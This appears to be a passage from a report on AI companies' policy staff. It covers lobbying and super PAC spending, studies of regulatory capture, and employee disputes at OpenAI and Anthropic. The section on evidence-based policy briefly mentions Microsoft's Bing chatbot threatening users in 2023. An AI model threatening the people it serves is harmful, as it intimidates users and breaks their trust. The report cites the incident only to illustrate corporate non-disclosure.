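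| OpenAI | 0.38 | About 1.8 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.53 | 4 employees, late 2025 |
| Anthropic | At least 0.05 (Jul–Sep) | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 7 employees, mid-2026 |
| Google (Alphabet from 2024) | 3.0 (Jul–Sep) | About 14.8 | 16.62 | 4.13 | 5.3 | – | 111 in total, mid-2026 |
| Meta | 5.1 (Jul–Sep) | About 24.3 | 26.29 | 7.1 | Nearly 6 | 5.9 | 86 in total, mid-2026 |
| Microsoft | 2.3 (Jul–Sep) | About 10.3 | 10.1 | – | About 3 | – | 63 on AI, 2025 |

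PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites the Financial Times for OpenAI's 2023 figure. Issue One's totals imply a slightly lower figure.

Lobbying totals depend partly on which definition of lobbying a company uses. Companies can use the one in the lobbying law, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or one from the tax code, as the chipmaker Nvidia does. A watchdog group put the three companies' spending for the third quarter of 2026 at $7.5 million, but their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the accounting methods.

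The published counts also don't show what share of each company's lobbyists are employees. Issue One's figures for Alphabet and Meta combine employees with lobbyists from outside firms, while its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic cover only employees. For Anthropic, payments to outside firms give a rough idea of how much it relies on them. By late 2025 it had paid about $1 million to three firms, according to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying. That was about a third of what the company had reported spending by then. Anthropic has used firms aligned with each party, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

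Lobbying spending has grown fastest at the two newest companies. Anthropic spent $220,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly ten times as much. OpenAI now spends almost as much in one quarter as it did in all of 2024. Meta's third-quarter spending rose only from $5.1 million in 2023 to $5.9 million in 2026, but it is still more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

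Newcomers to AI lobbying also face far more competition for officials' attention. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched federal lobbying reports for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. It found that the number of people lobbying on these subjects rose from 1,332 in 2022 (11% of all federal lobbyists) to 3,570 in 2025 (26%). Most of them also lobbied on other subjects, so the study doesn't show how much time they spent on AI.

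### Election money

Companies and their executives also spend money on elections, often through super PACs. These groups can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

The largest super PAC in the AI industry, Leading the Future, wants one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm have given it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have given $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that the PAC's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. By October 2026, the PAC was trying to influence at least 48 congressional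 races.

A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Reuters that the group wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Brockman wrote in 2025 that supporting AI didn't mean opposing regulation. Critics reply that the group has spent its money opposing candidates who support regulation. The Brockmans may have had second thoughts, since the New York Times reported in September that they had withdrawn a pledge of another $25 million. The group declined to comment on the report.

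In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and by October it had given at least $40 million. CNN's Hadas Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sideline" while others made AI policy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means steering regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. Anthropic and Sacks could both be partly right, because a company can sincerely support a rule that also hurts its competitors.

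Meta has set up two super PACs, one of which promised tens of millions of dollars for state candidates who support AI. Each Anthropic employee can give up to $5,000 a year to the company's ordinary PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### How separate OpenAI is from Leading the Future

OpenAI's stated policy is not to fund PACs, super PACs or the political non-profits that often work with them. In February 2026 Lehane told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending and thought AI should transcend party politics. OpenAI says the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. After some employees objected to the connection, it said in a public post on June 1 that it doesn't direct Leading the Future or have any insight into its operations.

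Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* casts doubt on this account. Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the super PAC. People in AI policy also believe he chose one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied it when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with the super PAC, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say".

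Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders make all the decisions. OpenAI said Lehane was consulted at the start but is not involved now. Leamer may have named the company when he meant Brockman. Super PACs have to name their donors, but Build American AI doesn't have to, so what he meant can't be determined from public records.

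Transformer also reported that Build American AI endorsed the Illinois audit bill soon after OpenAI did. That fits with OpenAI having some influence over the group, but the bill had already passed, so the group risked little by endorsing it. Andreessen Horowitz, which has given twice as much as the Brockmans, backs another group that opposed the same bill. The reporting shows that a senior policy executive helped start the super PAC, but not that OpenAI funds or runs it.

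### What employees gave

Staff don't always give to the same side as their bosses. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him while Brockman's side was trying to defeat him. Anthropic's employees gave to the same side as their executives.

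These figures show that people can work at OpenAI and openly fund a candidate its president opposes. They don't show what most employees think, because large donors aren't typical of a workforce. They also aren't evidence about policy staff, who may be more careful with public donations because they have to work with both parties.

### Whether money now matters more than ideas

Lobbying is a growing part of policy work, but it still provides few jobs. Anthropic had four in-house lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025 and seven in early 2026. All seven had worked in Congress or the executive branch, so a researcher with good ideas about model testing is unlikely to get a job like this. Anthropic's first-quarter filing (2026) lists three new lobbyists: a former House committee employee, a former White House liaison to the Senate, and someone who had been a congressman's deputy chief of staff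 until that January. The last went almost straight from government to the company, unlike most of the senior recruits whose careers are public.

Election spending is larger still. Anthropic has given Public First Action more than four times the total federal lobbying expenses it has reported since 2024. The Brockmans gave Leading the Future nearly three times what OpenAI has reported since it began lobbying. These sums, along with Anthropic's decision to advertise for a Political Programs Lead, suggest that influence now depends more on money and political skill than on policy ideas.

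The history of safety frameworks is evidence against that inference. Anthropic reported very little lobbying spending in 2023, when it published the first safety framework of the kind that SB 53 later made compulsory. In this case, a written policy had more influence than Anthropic's lobbying at the time. But AI policy was at an early stage in 2023, and a new idea might need more political support to get as far today.

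A company may also spend more on lobbying because it is under threat. Anthropic's three record quarters of lobbying spending in 2026 coincided with its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Someone who compared only spending and results might conclude that the lobbying had made the government more hostile.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the spending has had mixed results. She told the Financial Times that the industry "lost resoundingly" when it tried to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports in Greek. But she called the second quarter of 2026 a good one for the companies because little else had changed in regulation, which she credited to their lobbying. That may be right, though Congress often fails to pass laws for reasons other than lobbying.

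The larger companies' totals are an especially poor measure of influence over AI rules. Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on privacy, content moderation, digital taxes and trade, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Tanglis and O'Grady counted 55 Meta lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, while Issue One counted 89 Meta lobbyists in all. The two counts used different methods, but a good part of Meta's $26 million evidently went to lobbying on other issues.

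This evidence is also biased, because governments require companies to report money and contacts but not a memo that changed an executive's mind. Spending records will therefore make money look more important than ideas, even if the two matter equally. Political groups also need policy ideas. Leading the Future and Public First Action disagree about what the law should be, and somebody has to write the proposals they promote.

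Lobbyists need to know about more subjects than they used to. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy compares AI to semiconductors on export controls, to telecoms or power on infrastructure, to defence on procurement, and to social media on liability. "No single playbook covers that," he said, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). This favours applicants who combine political experience with knowledge of one of these fields over those with only good contacts.

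An applicant can look up a company's filings before an interview and see which bills it lobbied on, whom it contacted and where its lobbyists used to work. The applicant can reasonably ask in the interview which side the company took on each bill, because policy staff may have to defend that position.

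## What research on industry influence has found

Researchers have described many of the ways AI companies influence regulation, but they haven't measured how much of that influence comes from policy staff. Most of this research is about regulatory capture.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies want to be regulated because an expensive licence keeps new competitors out. Later theorists defined regulatory capture more broadly. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, covers any process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", which includes nearly all lobbying, even lobbying that improves a law.

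Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a narrower test for capture. A policy counts only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about, so a good law that companies lobbied for isn't capture. Rules that are too weak can qualify, as can rules that shut out competitors.

This test is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. If a company persuades a state to drop independent audits from a bill, people who think audits catch dangerous models will call it capture, but others will call it an improvement because they think audits produce only paperwork.

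Supporters of policy jobs and critics of industry influence can describe the same event in opposite terms. 80,000 Hours counts it in Anthropic's favour that its safety framework prompted other companies to write their own. A think-tank executive who spoke to Wei and colleagues worried that announcements like that framework "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting isn't always harmful. Still, evidence that policy staff influence the law is also evidence that companies have a means of capturing it.

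### Seventeen interviews about US policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024, before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. They found the experts through lists of AI policy specialists, web searches, referrals, and staff pages of government bodies and civil society groups. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staff, five were academics or researchers, and the rest worked for think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, four of them in Europe. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

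Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy, could add to it, and then said which mattered most in AI. The table lists the six that came up most often. Its last column matches each one to duties in the companies' job advertisements. The match is rough because Wei and colleagues didn't ask which employees do what.

| Channel | Interviews out of 17 | What companies do | Policy staff's likely part |
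|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems, measurements and solutions officials consider | Large: drafting frameworks, briefing officials |
| Advocacy | 13 | Make their case directly to officials | Large: the main work of public policy staff |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | Moderate: running research partnerships and expert councils |
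| Information management | 9 | Choose what to disclose and what to withhold | Moderate: writing risk reports, answering officials' questions |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for prominent people | Small: mostly executives and well-known engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists and news coverage | Small: mostly communications staff |

The two channels experts mentioned most also best match the daily work of policy staff. Agenda-setting can be as ordinary as holding a workshop for officials on which harms matter most, or suggesting a way to measure them. A former congressional staffer described a subtler form, in which companies shift an argument to technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better and can produce at will. A policy employee who explains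 model evaluations to a legislator may be shifting the argument in the same way, intentionally or not.

Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were an important channel of influence at the time. The AI industry's large super PACs came later, so interviewees might answer differently now.

Most experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of those doubted that such barriers mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

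The exact counts mean little because there were only 17 interviews. They show in how many interviews a channel came up, and people can easily think of a channel that has little effect. The list shown to interviewees may also have prompted some answers. Excluding current company employees made sense for a study of undue influence, but it left out the people who know most about what policy teams do, including any who had argued for stricter rules inside their companies.

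### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for mechanisms of regulatory capture and found 249 instances. Seven experts had met weekly for ten months to draw up the list of 27 mechanisms, which fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles such as the revolving door, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

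The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. For the other 75, it searched Google News for coverage around three international AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations. It kept only Reuters stories, filtered them by words in the title, and sampled from the 181 that looked relevant. All but 11 of the Reuters articles contained at least one mechanism.

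Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then discussed every difference and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For example, one coder had read a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic pressure on the German government. The team decided that this label should apply only to explicit threats, so they removed it. Discussion like this catches mistakes, but because the coders agreed so little at first, another team using the same list could reach quite a different total.

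Claims about knowledge and public debate were the most common kind of mechanism, followed by evasion of laws such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. The most common arguments used to justify the industry's position were that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and that it creates red tape, which appeared in 15.

News coverage is good evidence of what companies and politicians say in public but poor evidence of how often they do things in private. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared with each other but in only 3% of the Reuters articles, although companies weren't lobbying any less in the weeks that Reuters covered. People interested in capture share stories about lobbying, while a news agency reports on summits, lawsuits and speeches. A routine meeting between a policy manager and a legislator's aide rarely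 makes the news.

Birhane and colleagues also count attempts at capture, whether or not they worked. The 27 mechanisms include exaggerating what AI can do and complaining of unfair treatment. Wei and colleagues would count neither as capture unless it led to a policy that harmed the public. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they write that their study doesn't try to measure how much capture occurs or determine what causes it.

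### What companies submit to regulators

Writing to regulators is an ordinary part of public policy work. When a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it usually opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can send comments. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 40 dockets about AI from ten agencies. They excluded duplicates, mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, then used a language model to identify the sources that the remaining 2,664 comments cited.

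Scholars had warned that companies could control regulators' decisions by flooding them with technical material, but in these comments businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. The table compares comments of equal length.

| Who commented | Citations compared with businesses | Most distinctive kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | Research articles, at about eight times the business rate |
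| Civil society groups | 2.3 times as many | More of every kind |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many | Research articles and government documents |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many | Laws and court cases, at over three times the business rate |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many | Fewer of every kind |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited much more law but no more research than businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to them. Few advertisements for company policy jobs ask for legal knowledge, which fits this explanation.

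Companies were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. About half of business comments did so at least once, but 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, produced 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that hadn't yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat the peer-review result as exploratory and don't assume that peer-reviewed work is better.

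The study is the most systematic of its kind, but citations are an imperfect measure of evidence. A company that describes its own unpublished tests may give the agency information no one else could, without citing anything. The "website" category includes both technical reports and marketing posts. The business category isn't limited to frontier AI companies, so its averages may not describe OpenAI or Anthropic. The language model found only 81% to 90% of the citations that human readers had marked in a test set.

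The study also doesn't show whether the comments changed anything, since many of the dockets haven't led to a rule. Research on other subjects has had mixed results. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others showing that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court. An employee who finds the company's letter quoted in a final rule therefore can't be sure that it had any effect.

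### Safety and evidence as arguments for delay

Some scholars think companies can use safety work to avoid binding rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 between technology that helps a company avoid an existing law and efforts to change future law. They put safety evaluations in the second group. They argue that companies become the technical authority on safety by developing the tests, and that regulators come to favour voluntary commitments over legal duties.

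Two of Yew and Judge's examples come from letters about regulation. In 2023 OpenAI's Anna Makanju called evaluation practices "nascent" and suggested that governments concentrate on helping them mature. In 2024 Dario Amodei cited how new the science was as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Both statements were convenient for their companies but also true. Yew and Judge recognise this problem, and claim only that the safety methods can also have a political use, not that the methods fail or that companies describe them falsely.

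Their paper is an argument with examples, so it can't show how often this happens or whether it succeeds. The history of safety frameworks partly supports its argument. Voluntary frameworks didn't prevent legislation in California, but they became the model for a law much milder than the one Governor Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the related argument that demands for more evidence can delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science wasn't settled. In AI, companies own much of the evidence and choose what to publish, so lawmakers who wait for it may wait a long time. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.

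Casper and colleagues also found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article was later updated with a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. The ties don't show that the article was wrong, but readers could have judged it better if they had known about them. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as an agent of industry.

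In their study of comments to regulators, Tran and colleagues point out that businesses call for evidence-based policy but cite less evidence than almost any other group of commenters.

### Why regulators still need company expertise

Wei and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed account of these channels, also call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable", because it gives regulators technical knowledge and shows them what companies are doing.

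Suppose a draft rule requires a new safety report every time a developer changes a model. A company's policy manager points out that developers adjust their models almost weekly, a pace described in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). The regulator improves the rule by limiting it to "substantial" changes. The manager then offers a definition of "substantial" that would exempt nearly every update the company makes. If the regulator can't tell that the definition is too narrow, the manager has gone from helping the regulator to capturing it within one meeting, and may sincerely think both suggestions were reasonable.

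A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. At a hearing, the former officials gave Congress a mixture of "genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. Listeners with less expertise than the witnesses would have struggled to separate the two.

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that industry keeps gaining influence because policymakers know they lack expertise and turn to those who have it, which in AI often means the dominant companies. The case for industry participation in policymaking is therefore strongest where officials can check the companies' advice with someone else.

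### Accusations from opposite sides

People who want more regulation and people who want less both accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. In October 2025, David Sacks of the White House wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

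Amodei published a statement disputing what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's positions. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, whose venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to impose laws on the whole country.

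Sacks's accusation follows Stigler's theory, in which a leading company wants rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, fits that theory poorly because its strictest duties don't apply to smaller developers. Sacks could reply that having many different state laws still worries investors in smaller companies. But the fear of AI that Anthropic's head of policy openly expresses isn't evidence that the company plans to hurt competitors.

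Other critics, including Birhane and colleagues, think companies have made regulation too weak. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the industry convinced the US government to let company-centred expertise lead its approach to AI, and that much of the industry then fought even the narrow duties in SB 1047. *Law Proofing the Future* draws the opposite lesson from the danger of industry influence, warning that lawmakers who regulate in haste may give dominant companies the influence they want.

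Accusing others of regulatory capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors who make the accusation, including Andreessen Horowitz. They cite research on Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped justify deregulating the ride-for-hire industry. People in company policy jobs are likely to hear the accusation whether their company lobbies for or against regulation.

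### Comparing the studies

The studies agree that companies' influence depends heavily on ideas and information. Agenda-setting came up most in the interviews, claims about knowledge and public debate were most common in the news articles, and the papers by Yew and Judge and by Casper and colleagues describe arguments that companies use. This is some evidence against the impression spending records can easily give, that money has become the main source of influence. However, the four findings are not all independent, because Birhane and colleagues drew on Wei and colleagues' work when they reviewed the known forms of capture, and researchers who look for the same things are more likely to find them.

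The studies that seem to conflict mostly measure different things. Advocacy came up in 13 of 17 interviews, while lobbying appeared in only 3% of the Reuters articles, because experts know about meetings that reporters don't cover. Companies can have the information advantage that interviewees described and still cite few sources in their letters, since much of what they know is unpublished.

None of the studies isolates the effect of policy staff, because all of them treat a company or a whole industry as a single actor. A speech by a chief executive and a memo by a policy manager count equally as industry influence. A researcher could separate them only with the private drafts that are also missing from the case histories, or by comparing similar companies with and without experienced policy staff.

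### Remedies and what they would mean for policy staff

Researchers propose remedies that would change policy jobs in different ways.

| Remedy | Who discusses it | Likely effect on a company policy job |
|---|---|---|
| Public records of meetings and gifts | Wei and colleagues | Contacts with officials would become visible to journalists and competitors |
| Stricter ethics rules on moves between government and industry | Wei and colleagues | Former officials might have to wait before joining or avoid certain subjects |
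| More technical staff and money for government | Wei and colleagues | Officials could check what company staff tell them |
| Earlier access to policymaking for outside groups | Wei and colleagues | Staff would face critics before officials had settled on a draft |
| Declarations of conflicts of interest | Birhane and colleagues | Staff who advise on rules or publish research would have to declare company ties |
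| Rules that help people identify and study AI's risks | Casper and colleagues | Frontier governance staff would have more to document and less choice about what to disclose |
| Competing private regulators | *Regulatory Markets*, Ball | Staff would deal with private certifiers as well as officials |

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. A published list of meetings shows who met but not what they said. Stricter rules on moving between companies and government also have a drawback, because government needs people who understand the companies. Consulting more groups takes time, which is a problem when the technology changes quickly.

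Building up government's own expertise is the most direct way to reduce officials' dependence on companies. It would also reduce the influence of company staff, including those who took the job to help officials understand AI. Staff who valued being the only expert in the room would lose by this, but those who wanted to help officials should welcome it and might even move to one of the new government posts.

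Many of the interviewees thought targeted reforms could do little about influence that comes through friendships and shared assumptions, though one suggested that officials could at least learn to watch for it. Policy staff could do the same, since part of their job is to be liked and trusted by the people who regulate their employer.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments oversee several private regulators, which would compete to supervise AI companies. A government might then watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and it could compare the information the regulators provided. But a private regulator that sells its services to AI companies might help them cheat, so the government would still need money and staff of its own.

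Ball proposes a voluntary version. A developer that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, and the government would authorise and oversee the private bodies. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have no such oversight. Ball wrote his proposal while working for think tanks, and he now works on OpenAI's ideas for legislation. If OpenAI adopts parts of his plan, researchers will have a rare chance to compare the company's position with what one of its policy staff wanted before he joined.

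## What insiders and surveyed experts say about freedom to act

Insiders say policy staff are fairly free in how they advise and draft but have much less say over what their company supports. Most of the public testimony comes from OpenAI, so this may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI changed its political stance in 2026 while employees were protesting, but those who protested by name were mostly technical researchers.

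Unlike lobbying records and statutes, testimony can show what happened inside a company, but every witness has something at stake. People who resigned may have a grievance or now run an organisation that raises money by criticising the companies. Those who stayed have a salary, shares and colleagues to protect. Anonymous sources can speak more freely, but readers can't check who they are or what they could have seen.

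Employees who are content also have little reason to go public. When whistleblowers criticised OpenAI in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that most employees seemed content and that people still competed for jobs there. The whistleblowers may have been right about the company even if few of their colleagues agreed.

### Why Miles Brundage left OpenAI

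*Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which Brundage published in October 2024, is the fullest first-hand account by a senior policy employee. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a researcher on the policy team and then as head of policy research. In his last role, he advised executives and the board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

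Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI. He wanted to publish on more subjects than he could there, he wanted to be, and to appear, less biased, and he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He couldn't say which reason mattered most.

Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Brundage, OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Brundage himself put it more mildly, writing that OpenAI had become so prominent, and that people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

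The mildness may reflect his position. In his acknowledgements, Brundage thanks Sam Altman and OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, among many others, for comments on earlier versions of the post. OpenAI had also offered him funding and early access to models for his next project, with no review of what he published, and he was considering the offer. None of this shows that he held anything back, but he had reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

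His account also supports the view that policy staff can shape a company's own practices. He credits his teams with starting OpenAI's program of outside testers who attack its models to find weaknesses, and with driving the first several system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. He thought working at OpenAI was a good choice for many or most people. But he thought policy research, more often than safety or security work, was better done outside, partly because people are right to question policy ideas from an industry that stands to gain from them.

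After Brundage left, OpenAI split up his team. The economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. A colleague who had worked with him on frontier policy resigned soon afterwards, telling staff that there no longer seemed to be a place at OpenAI for that kind of research. The colleague was also grateful that the company had paid for such unusual work for more than three years. A policy researcher's freedom may therefore depend on their team surviving, even when nobody censors their papers.

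Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, was much more critical. He told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August, and that the others were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. These are one former employee's estimates, and they cover technical researchers as well as governance staff. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team, also complained when he resigned that the company had put products before safety.

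### People who criticise from inside

Some policy staff speak bluntly without leaving their jobs. In August 2022, Clark (2022), by then at Anthropic, wrote that a surprisingly large share of AI policy work at big technology companies was distracting governments by getting officials to look at one area of technology and away from another. He added that most of the AI policy people he spoke to seemed uninterested in how the technology works.

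Clark had offered his followers one "spicy take" for every like, so he was trying to be provocative. He gave no figures and was describing large technology companies generally. Still, he had led policy at OpenAI and knew many of the people he was describing. In a passage Boucher quotes, Clark also expected companies to achieve "mass regulatory capture" unless governments quickly developed the capacity to regulate them. He evidently thought it possible to hold that view and work at a frontier company.

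But Clark co-founded Anthropic, and a newly hired policy manager can't assume the same freedom. Dean Ball secured the right to publish without approval before he joined OpenAI in 2026, but he already had a large readership and had worked in the White House. Judging by these two cases, freedom to speak depends a good deal on the standing a person already has.

Researchers at Anthropic have also criticised the company openly. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. More than 1,000 people signed a petition about pacing frontier AI development, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed letters of this kind. Policy staff at Google DeepMind or Meta have given much less public testimony, perhaps because they are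 happier, more cautious or of less interest to reporters.

### The dispute over SB 1047 in 2024

Chris Lehane replaced Anna Makanju as OpenAI's head of policy during the fight over SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that Makanju was "a straight shooter" who cared about AI safety, but he had not worked directly with Lehane and so had little basis for comparing the two.

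A former employee said OpenAI's opposition to the bill surprised some longtime staff, who saw the bill as a fairly light measure. In early September a group of them signed an open letter asking Newsom to support it. Kwon had sent staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wanted to, but the company continued to oppose the bill.

A few weeks later *The New Yorker* published a profile of Lehane and his work for the cryptocurrency industry. Some staff who hadn't known his history were shocked, and the former employee remembered wondering why OpenAI employed him.

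OpenAI says it already opposed SB 1047 before Lehane got the policy job, so his arrival may not have caused the opposition. Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, including some who admire Lehane, but much of the detail about the mood inside the company comes from one former employee who feared retaliation. The open letter is firmer evidence, and it shows that staff could disagree in public but did not change the company's position.

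Freedom to sign a letter is also less useful to some employees than to others. An engineer could sign in support of the bill and go back to training models, but a government affairs manager who signed might have to explain to a legislator the next day why the company wanted the bill stopped.

### The dispute over Leading the Future in 2026

Staff got more of what they wanted two years later, when they objected to OpenAI's links with Leading the Future, a super PAC that its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund. They were also unhappy with OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

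Employees took both complaints to the global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to explain the company's connection to the super PAC, an employee told Transformer. Around this time, OpenAI dropped its support for the liability bill and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill that required audits.

Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that Kwon previewed a public statement for staff on June 1. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that no outside political group spoke for it and promised to be open about it if it ever started funding super PACs or candidates. It also wrote that groups campaigning on AI shouldn't fake grassroots support.

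Ten days later, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction for them, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he never announced this publicly and that it came out only when *The New York Times* obtained the message.

The protest continued after these concessions. Stan reports that in July some employees together pledged over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. By September OpenAI was asking for more regulation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress passed them. At the last minute, OpenAI also backed a California bill on independent audits.

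| What employees objected to | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| The company's apparent link to the super PAC | OpenAI publicly denied that the group spoke for it | The statement left out Lehane's part in setting the group up |
| Brockman's donations | He told staff that he had no plans to give more | The group kept his first donation and went on spending |
| Support for the Illinois liability bill | OpenAI dropped it and endorsed a stronger bill | OpenAI says its own technology, not staff debate, drives its positions |

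Reuters reported that in late October Leading the Future was still spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI. Lehane was still in charge of global affairs.

### How much the protest achieved

Brockman's message is the best evidence that employees influenced his decision, because he himself linked the super PAC to their unhappiness. The Guardrails Alliance also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it benefits from presenting its opponents as divided.

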